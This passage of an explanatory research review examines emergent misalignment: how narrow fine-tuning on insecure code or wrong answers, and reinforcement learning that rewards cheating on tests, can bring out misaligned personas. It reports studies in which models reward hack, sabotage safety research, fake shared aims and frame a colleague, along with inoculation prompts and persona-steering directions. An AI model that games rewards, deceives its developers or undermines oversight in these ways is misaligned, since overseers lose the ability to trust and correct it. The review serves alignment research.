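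The idea predates its name, and Marks and colleagues credit it to Andreas's work on models that track an author's beliefs, Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play, and a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, among others. Their version adds predictions about training. For instance, when researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began to give the number of US states as 38, as a nineteenth-century writer might have.

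A small calculation shows how few examples such an inference needs. Suppose the Assistant's code could come from a careful assistant, a careless programmer or a saboteur, with probabilities of 97%, 2.9% and 0.1% before training. In response to an ordinary request, the careful assistant writes insecure code 2% of the time, the careless programmer 30% and the saboteur 60%. After each insecure answer, Bayes' rule multiplies each author's probability by that author's rate of insecure code, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

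| Insecure answers seen | Careful assistant | Careless programmer | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 67.6% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 77.7% | 10.7% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 2.8% | 97.2% |

The first two answers mostly suggest carelessness, because careless programmers are far more common than saboteurs. But each further answer adds one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds of sabotage over carelessness, so sabotage is the more likely explanation after five answers.

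Now suppose the user asks for vulnerable code to show a class. All three characters would help, say nine times in ten. Each example multiplies all three weights by 0.9, and rescaling returns them to their original values. Even six thousand such examples would give no evidence about which of the three wrote them, so the teaching control should not change a model's character.

The same arithmetic suggests what happens when developers mix bad examples with good ones. Add a fourth character, who sabotages code but behaves well otherwise. This character and the general saboteur write insecure code equally often, so training on insecure code leaves their relative odds where pretraining set them. This may be one reason why trained models misbehave on only some unrelated questions. Adding harmless conversations changes those odds. If the general saboteur is half as likely as the part-time saboteur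 to give each harmless answer, twenty such answers cut the general saboteur's relative odds by a factor of about a million, leaving mainly the part-time saboteur.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, and GPT-4.1 to fewer than 2.1%. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) asked for each answer as a Python string, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code. Even if GPT-4.1 gave such answers once in a thousand times before this training, a rise to 31.2% needs a KL divergence of only about 2.2 bits per response.

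An everyday topic can also be the cue. In another test, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing. The effect can also survive later training on good examples. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python cue, about ten times its rate without the cue. Dubiński and colleagues describe such models as having conditional personas.

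The persona account may be too flexible, because it could also have explained the opposite result. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better. If training on it had made models clumsy and kind, the same account could have explained this as evidence favoring the careless programmer. The calculation above would also have favored the careless programmer if careless programmers wrote insecure code as often as saboteurs. Nobody has measured these probabilities in a real model. The training examples do look more deliberate than ordinary mistakes, but the account still needs to be tested on predictions made in advance.

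### Changing the evidence with one sentence

Inoculation prompting comes close to testing whether training works by inference about the author. Developers add a short instruction calling for the unwanted behavior to the training examples, then remove the instruction when they use the model. If training does work by such inference, an instruction that already accounts for the behavior should leave the model less to infer about the author.

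In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this with harmless habits. They rewrote the answers to grade-school math problems in capitalized Spanish. A model trained on these answers used both Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. In a second test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding that instruction only to the Spanish half produced a model that reliably spoke French.

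The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example in three datasets that had each caused broad misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd tastes in art and music. The sentence greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, though the models still learned the narrow behavior. The third dataset is strange because its answers, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, harm nobody. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nonetheless treats such answers as signs of ill will, but this explanation again shows how easily the persona account can be stretched to fit a result.

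Their controls show that the meaning of the instruction matters. An instruction describing a model whose code often contains a subtle error was effective, but a placebo with nearly the same wording that left out the error had no protective effect. An instruction's effect can also depend on something the model has just learned. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these made-up associations worked as inoculations only after this training.

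A six-word instruction, repeated unchanged, can change what a model learns from thousands of training examples. The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the weights to change in general. In terms of mode weights, the instruction raises the odds of the saboteur mode while it is present, so training raises them less when it is absent.

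Inoculation may leave an unwanted persona likely to appear in contexts that resemble the inoculating instruction. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The inoculation worked in nine of ten training runs when the models were tested without a system prompt. When the sentence was put back, the models identified as Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% of the time without inoculation. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought out the persona at a substantial rate, as did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original.

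This is hard to explain with a theory based purely on meaning. A sensible reader would not take an instruction to avoid odd characters as a reason to play Hitler. The trained models seem to have learned partly from the surface form of the prompt, which isn't needed to infer the author's character. Training on the model's own responses helps but doesn't solve the problem. In a test with wrong answers to trivia questions, the original inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had trained on its own responses, and 21.6% when it had trained on another model's.

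### When the reward is for cheating

Developers don't intend to train models on insecure code, but they do use rewards that a model can earn by cheating, which is called reward hacking. For example, a coding task might reward any program that passes the tests, and a model might get its program counted as passing by ending it before the tests run. The reward then reinforces cheating, even though no one intended it to.

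In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that cheating of this kind could lead to broader misconduct. They told a model about possible cheats, either through hints in the prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the cheats worked. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Inoculation prompting prevented this broader misconduct more reliably than the other remedies Anthropic tried.

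Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the study exactly, because the model and its training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt it with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. With hints in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat in most settings, even though the prompt also told them not to. The broader misconduct appeared much less consistently.

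Most of the increase came from a single test, in which the model acts as a trading assistant. The firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager breaks the rules, and the model can fabricate a violation. A seven-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of attempts after learning the cheats from documents. The same model gave misaligned answers only 2.5% of the time on the questions used in the insecure-code research. GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned in one version of the experiment.

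Wang and colleagues had also found mixed effects in models that cheated on real coding tasks. These models showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but they didn't become broadly malicious. So if a reward for cheating selects a character, that character is not always as malicious as the one that training on bad medical advice brings out. In a person, gaming a test is weaker evidence of malice than giving bad medical advice.

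Jose and Stastny, by contrast, got a clear effect from very little training. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to pass, and included hints about the cheats in the prompt. GRPO training lasted 24 steps, with four problems per step. Even if the model had made 64 attempts at every problem, the pass-or-fail grades would have carried at most 6,144 bits, less than a kilobyte. By the end, the models cheated on nearly every attempt and scored worse on a set of ten measures of misconduct unrelated to programming.

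GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group gets the same reward, so all of the broader change had to come from the short period when the model switched from honest attempts to cheating. Misalignment rose as cheating became more common, then leveled off.

Adding an instruction that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" kept misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no such benefit, but their misalignment rates were low and their error bars wide, which makes their inoculation results hard to interpret, as acknowledged in a discussion of their post.

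Jose and Stastny then tried to supply the same message in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents (some 200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. On the persona account this should work, because facts about the Assistant are also evidence about its persona. Marks and colleagues cite a model that answered in German when told to play an assistant called Pangolin, after learning only from written statements that Pangolin answers in German.

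The documents appeared to work. The model described reward hacking favorably, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after the same reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been given the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the least misaligned run with the documents scored 0.37, and the most misaligned run without them scored 0.36.

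A single sentence during training thus had an effect that 200 million tokens of documents beforehand did not. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had tied cheating to bad character too firmly for the documents to undo. In a further test, they wrote documents that linked reward hacking to moral reasoning that judges acts by their consequences. Untouched models showed no such link, but models trained on these documents adopted that style of reasoning when they learned to cheat. Adding new links between traits was apparently easier than breaking old ones, at least with this one model and this amount of text. The failure to break the old link contradicts a prediction of the persona account, though one could argue that the documents were weak evidence against a strong prior.

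### Rival explanations

In the persona account, training changes only the weight of each mode in the mixture formula. Some evidence suggests that harmful training also changes what a model writes within each mode.

Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, meaning damage to a model's ability to play distinct and steady characters. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 people, ten times per question. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before training on insecure code and in 73% afterward. In all four model families, repeated answers from the same character also became less stable.

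The 100 people's average answers moved further apart, by 70% on Costa and Vicente's measure. They should have become more alike if one dark character had simply taken over. The models' scores on a broad test of knowledge showed no detectable drop, so they had not lost their general ability.

The results of harmless training weaken the case. Training on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers, to 48%, and reduced the stability of answers by an average of 60% across the four families, compared with 75% for insecure code. Much of the apparent collapse is therefore a side effect of narrow training in general. On a second questionnaire, about personality, the difference was clearer for extreme answers, which rose from 30% to 60% after insecure code and fell slightly after secure code. Costa and Vicente say collapse may accompany a change in persona weights, and their evidence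 doesn't support a stronger claim.

Another difficulty is that the new character isn't always consistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful example, then asked each version whether it more closely resembled a well-behaved AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials, while those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the well-behaved one every time.

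Weckauff and colleagues asked 350 test questions ten times each and kept the most harmful answer to each question. In the second group, the version trained on security advice gave at least one harmful answer to 97% of the questions, and the one trained on legal advice did so for 92%. The model trained on insecure code was also asked to pick out its own answer from a pair. It chose correctly 97% of the time when its answer was mild and 14% of the time when it was very harmful.

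A malicious character might deny being malicious, so the persona account can also explain this result. But then a self-description that matches the model's behavior can't count as evidence for the account. Weckauff and colleagues prefer a simpler reading, that some datasets strengthen harmful traits without strengthening the traits behind self-description. If so, training selects groups of traits smaller than a whole character.

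A third explanation concerns what a model already treats as true. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematics problems, none of them harmful in content, at five levels of wrongness. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. Wrong answers about trivia, cooking and sports produced the same pattern. In multiple-choice tests, the trained models still gave the true answers higher probability than the false ones they had learned to state.

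Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then taught the model one falsehood at a time, each contradicting one of 12 facts that the model had strongly favored. One set of training texts came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. Another set described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true, and it caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the first set, misalignment increased with how strongly the model's internal state still favored the true fact, with a correlation of 0.96 after excluding an outlier about Pluto.

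This account may conflict less than it appears to with the idea that the model infers a character from its training texts. A person who says something false is lying only if he knows it is false, so a false answer would be evidence of bad character only if the model has learned otherwise. The trained models did become more dishonest on the measures that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used. However, applying the same measures to the training texts in advance didn't predict which version would do more damage, and neither did filters for harmful content. If the model is inferring a character, current tools don't detect the evidence it relies on.

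There are also signs that training affects more than what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that promised an easy probability question if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the base model usually split such cases about evenly. The coin flip was the user's, so this result would not obviously follow if training changed only the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's conduct that character explains.

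### Two cases in deployed products

Developers have seen models change character suddenly in their products, though without the controls of an experiment. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful on its own. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this reward had weakened the main one, which had limited flattery.

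OpenAI didn't disclose how many ratings it used, so nobody outside the company can estimate how much information the ratings carried. The company also changed several things at once. The episode is consistent with a weak signal selecting a flattering persona, but it could equally be that training taught the model directly to please people, with no inference about character.

The Grok case of July 2025 involved a much smaller signal. Grok, xAI's chatbot, began posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X. xAI said that the language model itself hadn't changed, but that an update to the surrounding software had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours. The company traced the behavior to a few lines that told Grok to be blunt without fear of offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like an engaging human.

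Those lines are roughly 60 tokens long, so at one to three bits per token they contain between 60 and 200 bits. Someone who already had both versions of the instructions would need only one bit to know whether to use the old or the new one.

Dubiński and colleagues tested much the same wording on another model, using a system prompt that tells it to speak bluntly, not to fear offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone of the post. The prompt produced no misalignment in ordinary GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code. In a version trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, it produced some of the highest misalignment rates they saw from any harmless-looking instruction. The effect of the same few dozen words therefore depends on which modes the weights already make likely.

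Grok's weights, its instructions and the posts it was answering all contributed to what it wrote, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed. An instruction to match the tone of an extremist's post might produce extremist replies through imitation, without a lasting change of persona. To isolate the effect of the instructions, xAI would have to run the old and new versions on the same posts, with the same weights, and count the extremist replies each produced.

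## What changes in word choices and inside the model

If post-training mostly selects behavior, the base model should already have traces of that behavior. Researchers look for them in the base model's next-token probabilities, where the tokens the trained model chooses should rank high. They also search the base model's activations for a direction that brings out the behavior.

### Where a trained model picks a different token

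Akgül and colleagues had base models answer the problems in MATH-500, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they gave the same preceding text to a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning and recorded its most probable token. The table shows how often the two models' most probable tokens differed.

| Base model and training method | New choice within the base model's top five | New choice outside the top five | Average rank of the new choice in the base model |
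|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 |

(PPO is an older relative of GRPO that trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going.)

The trained and base models choose different tokens at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the trained model's choice there is, on average, about the base model's second most likely token. At most of these positions the base model had high entropy, meaning it spread probability more evenly over the possible tokens. Its entropy was 8 to 13 times as high where the choices differed as where they matched.

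Akgül and colleagues' table shows that a few new choices came from outside the base model's top five, although they write that none did. These choices made up 0.01% to 0.12% of positions, or 1% to 3% of all the changes. In the PPO pair, the rate was about one token in 800, so a long solution will often contain one.

To test whether these few changes cause the higher scores, the researchers let the base model write and replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. Accuracy then matched the trained model's exactly, as it had to. Both models always take their top choice in this test, so replacing every disagreement reproduces the trained model's answer word for word.

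The control, which inserted random tokens from the base model's top twenty choices, is more informative. Accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse, so merely disturbing the text doesn't help. But a random draw from the top twenty is usually much less plausible than the second choice, so a fairer control would have inserted the base model's second choice each time.

Another test used the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy exceeded a fixed threshold, so any confident mistakes by the base model remained. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. The combination matched the trained model for one model pair, came close for another, and improved substantially on the base model for the other two. Much of the benefit of training therefore comes from positions where the base model was uncertain, though the trained model still supplied the tokens there.

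In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B write solutions and replaced its tokens with those of a GRPO-trained version wherever the two models' probabilities differed enough. After a set number of replacements, the base model finished alone. On AIME 2024, replacing about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained version's level. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of replacements, and the first few made a measurable difference. In the reverse test, about 29 base-model tokens per solution lowered the trained model's accuracy to 8%. Most of these tokens looked reasonable in context.

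How much changes depends on the training method. DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a looser cap on increases in probability and no KL penalty, produced a model that scored 44.8%, and reaching that level took about 280 inserted tokens. DAPO also overturned some choices the base model had been confident about. At the positions that changed most, over 80% of its first choices were among the base model's top three, compared with over 90% for the GRPO version. The team measured these shares on text the trained models wrote, which includes situations the base model would rarely reach by itself. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions than DAPO or GRPO did.

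### How a few forks redirect an answer

A single token can redirect the rest of an answer, much as a few words of French can keep a model writing in French. Suppose that at the end of a calculation a base model writes "The answer is" 60% of the time and "Let me check" 30% of the time, and that training swaps those figures. Once the text contains "Let me check", the base model would write most of the check without that training. In the parity study, the second token determined whether a response was one token long or fifty.

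The effects of small changes at several forks also multiply. Suppose a 1,000-token solution has 20 forks, a wrong branch at any of them makes it fail, and the base model takes the right branch 80% of the time. Its chance of getting through all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If training raises the 80% to 95%, that chance rises to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Only 2% of positions have changed, and the KL divergence is about 2.7 bits for the whole solution. Comparing the two models' most probable tokens would show no difference, because the right branch was already the most probable at every fork.

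The same multiplication limits what token comparisons can prove. Suppose the trained model's choice at each of 38 forks had a one-in-four chance under the base model. Each choice would be plausible on its own, but the base model would make all 38 only about once in 2⁷⁶ attempts, so the full path would be new for practical purposes. A list of plausible tokens therefore doesn't show that the base model can solve the problem. It might still be able to, because many other paths may lead to the same answer.

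Stronger evidence for selection comes from ReasonMaxxer, Akgül and colleagues' training method, which learns only from solutions the base model wrote before training. They sampled 20 solutions to each of 150 problems, kept 50 problems that had both right and wrong solutions, and trained a LoRA adapter on the 1,000 solutions to those problems. At positions where the next token was uncertain, training raised the probability of tokens from right solutions and lowered that of tokens from wrong ones. Everywhere else, a KL penalty kept the model close to the base.

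ReasonMaxxer raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics tests from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two public models trained from the same base with full reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%. ReasonMaxxer cost about $5 to run, compared with roughly $600 and $6,300 for the other two. Its 3,000 grades could carry at most 3,000 bits about which solutions were right, and it trained only on tokens the base model had already produced.

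The method that Akgül and colleagues describe as free of reinforcement learning uses the same right-or-wrong rewards and advantages as GRPO, but generates no new attempts during training. Some of the gain may also come from format. They measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 37.4% on MATH-500, while the researchers who trained on a single problem measured the same untrained model at 51.0%.

### Steering a base model with a trained model's timing

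Steering allows a more direct test of what the base model can do. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used this to ask whether a base model can already carry out steps such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. If it can, training may only have to teach it when to use them. Their method had three stages:

1. They collected a trained model's reasoning and sorted its sentences into 5 to 15 types with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a list of directions, using only a few at a time.
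2. For each type, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write the trained model's next token.
3. They ran both models on the same text. Where the two agreed on the next token, they kept it. Where the two disagreed, the trained model's activations determined the type of step, and the base model wrote the token with that type's vector added.

In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes every token and the trained model supplies the timing. Three of the trained models started from Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them easy to compare. Their scores on MATH500 were:

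| Trained model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Trained model's score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across four model sizes and three tests, hybrids closed about 76% of the gap to models that had only reinforcement learning, while steering just 5% to 12% of tokens. For the four "distilled" models, which learned by imitating another model's solutions, the average was about 8%. (Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, which matches their results only if QwQ-32B is included.)

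Controls on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs show that it matters which vector is added, as well as when. The full method closed about 77% of the gap. Adding the vector for a randomly chosen type of step closed only 20% to 28%, and adding random vectors of the same length made the base model perform worse than no steering.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while distillation also teaches new steps. The hybrids' 76% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The steering vectors were fitted to the trained model's own tokens, which is itself a small amount of training, and training as few as 13 numbers can raise a model's accuracy. The trained model also reads the text at every step, so its choice of when to steer may carry information about the particular problem. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that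 their low figures for distillation could reflect badly fitted vectors rather than new steps.

A study of one distilled model shows how training can build a new behavior from a signal the base model already has. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (July 2025) looked for the source of backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. They ran 300 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B through its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the base model's activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, then subtracted its average activations over the full traces.

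When Ward and colleagues added the base model's direction to the distilled model, it wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A direction from the distilled model's own activations had about as strong an effect. But neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction doesn't simply raise the probability of the word "wait", and it is active in much text that contains no backtracking. Ward and colleagues think it may be one of several signals that together trigger the behavior.

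Pretraining had therefore supplied a signal, but the base model had no backtracking for it to trigger, so fine-tuning had to connect the signal to that behavior. This falls between selection and construction, and it fits the low hybrid scores for distilled models. Ward and colleagues tested only this model, so we can't tell from their result whether reinforcement learning makes the same kind of connection.

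### Why reasoning gets longer

R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although neither of its rewards depended on length. If long reasoning is a latent mode, a single internal setting might control it. Researchers have found something close to this in trained models, where adding one direction to the activations lengthens the reasoning and subtracting it shortens it. *ThinkEdit* (2025) shows this for several models, and *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows it for a distilled seven-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. According to *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), directions that control length are already active after a model reads the question and before it starts to answer.

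Longer reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy, though. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), mild steering toward or away from stopping changed the length steadily but changed accuracy by only about 1%. Stronger steering away from stopping produced repetitive loops. In *ThinkEdit*, longer reasoning helped the larger models, with gains of up to 10%. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose fivefold, which a length setting alone is unlikely to explain. The experiments on length also relied largely on models already trained to reason. They show that length is easy to adjust after that training, but they don't establish that the base model had the same setting.

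The training formula may also favor length. In its original form, GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers of 200 and 2,000 tokens each have an advantage of −0.58, every token gets a push of −0.0029 in the short answer and −0.00029 in the long one. The penalty on each decision to keep writing is therefore only a tenth as large in the long answer. Among right answers, the formula favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger push. A model that fails most of the time could therefore drift toward longer wrong answers without becoming more accurate.

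This bias can lengthen responses even if the model has no latent mode of careful reasoning, as long as its responses vary in length. It can't explain R1-Zero's higher accuracy, but it could have contributed to its longer responses. In the parity study, by contrast, responses grew because only the long ones were reliably right. Researchers can separate the two causes by training the same base model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes the division by length.

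### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Researchers can run a similar test on character by looking for a persona's directions before doing the harmful training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read each response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as cautious. The response was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected the description.

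Nadaf repeated this for four subjects, including code and sports. Each subject gave a four-dimensional subspace (all the combinations of four directions) within the model's 5,120 dimensions. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, and most of what they shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

Removing a subspace means subtracting the part of each activation h that lies in it:

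h′ = h − VVᵀh,

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one that together span the subspace. Nadaf did this on every pass while fine-tuning the model on narrow bad advice. Without the removal, this fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned on a broad set of questions. With it, the figure was 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the figure at 27.5%.

Nadaf also added the persona subspace to the untouched model in increasing amounts. Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4%, more than the harmful fine-tuning had produced, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random direction of the same strength had no such effect. Other researchers had separately fine-tuned three models, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and all three had shifted in nearly the same internal direction. These results are what we would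 expect if fine-tuning selected an existing persona.

The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, and its score for giving that advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the removal stopped the narrow training from causing broader misalignment or stopped the model from learning to play a bad character at all. The random subspace was the same size as the persona subspace but may have carried much less of the model's normal activity, and Nadaf didn't run a control matched for activity. Removing the persona subspace after fine-tuning cut misalignment by only 36%, so the trained behavior may also depend on other parts of the model.

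All the results come from one model that had already been instruction-tuned. Its persona subspace overlaps considerably with a direction for the Assistant character. The overlap doesn't explain the effect, because Nadaf got the same 0.0% after removing that direction from the subspace. But post-training could still have created or sharpened the subspace.

Some of Nadaf's other measurements fit the persona account poorly. In the first training update, insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with an educational request, as the account predicts, but an update on harmless chat pushed it further than either. After 375 steps, Nadaf's models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. If anything, this reverses the original finding about the two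 kinds of request.

### Features for bad characters

Nadaf chose in advance which contrast to look for. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI instead searched 2.1 million directions, or features, learned by a sparse autoencoder they trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ranked the features by how much more active each became after fine-tuning on bad advice, tested the top 1,000 by steering, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment.

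The strongest of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and on prompts that get a model to break its rules by having it play a role. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad and OpenAI's tests still showed no misaligned answers. This extra activity might reflect a small increase in the mode's weight.

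Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm or satire. One of the satire features produced factual errors, while the toxic persona feature led to more suggestions of illegal acts but no more factual errors. Models fine-tuned on different subjects also activated different combinations of features. Like the inconsistent self-descriptions, this suggests that training may select something smaller than a whole character.

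Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Of the 126 features they picked as promising, 25 caused misalignment when added to a model. One feature in Gemma 3 27B is active on requests for an uncensored or "evil" assistant. Adding it raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Adding random features from the same pool had almost no effect.

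How much a feature grew during fine-tuning didn't predict how strongly it could steer the model. So even if steering with a feature causes misalignment, fine-tuning may not have relied on that feature.

Vetter and colleagues then looked for the kind of text these features might have come from. The models' pretraining data is private, so the researchers ranked a million pages from an open collection of web text by how strongly each activated the features. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

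Further training on pages like these didn't reliably bring out the model's bad characters, as it might have if such pages had taught the model those characters. Vetter and colleagues selected up to 1,000 pages for each of three features, removed web clutter and paired each page with a suitable prompt. Across three models, fine-tuning on these pairs produced misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and 32% of answers in that run were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers on the themes of the same pages. Fine-tuning on these raised misalignment in Gemma 3 to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers based on random pages raised it to only 4.0%, so the subject matter contributed as well as the question-and-answer format.

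OpenAI's results are similar. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

The persona account can explain this. A villainous answer to a user's question is direct evidence about the Assistant's character, whereas a web page about a villain is mainly evidence that its author writes about villains. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the Assistant's role. But the synthetic answers differed from the web pages in both phrasing and structure, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Either way, training on text that strongly activates a feature is not enough to make the matching behavior common.

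### What steering can show about origins

Steering shows that adding a direction is enough to bring out a behavior in the model under test, but not that the direction came from pretraining. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a network could form a direction for harmful characters during that training, because recognizing them makes refusals more accurate. Adding the direction to the finished model would then make it act like a villain, even if the base model had no such direction.

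Steering also doesn't provide an estimate of a mode's weight. A strong enough push can move activations further than any ordinary text would, into states the model might never reach in a realistic number of samples. A behavior that appears only under such a push doesn't count as a latent mode.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B from different points in pretraining to find out when directions formed. Base models don't reliably follow standing instructions, so the researchers described a character named Alex as, for example, intent on causing harm, and had the model continue the description. They found a direction for evil by comparing these continuations with ones about a harmless Alex, and found directions for flattery, rudeness and humor in the same way.

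The first usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherent text about the character. Directions from early copies of the model could still steer the final chat model, after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers) and reinforcement learning. Traits formed at different times, with the direction for evil reaching nearly full strength early and the one for humor barely working by the end of pretraining.

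The early directions were rough versions of the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Most of the findings held in a second model, Apertus-8B, but in that model, directions for evil from before a late stage of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version.

For these two models, this is good evidence that pretraining supplies directions for character traits and that post-training mostly leaves them in place. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't fine-tune either model on bad advice, so their results don't show whether emergent misalignment uses the same directions. Nadaf found a subspace that harmful fine-tuning appears to need, but its origin is unknown. Nadaf says the most valuable remaining measurement is to repeat the extraction on a base model, and the base version of Qwen2.5-14B is public.

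## Evidence that reward can also build new abilities

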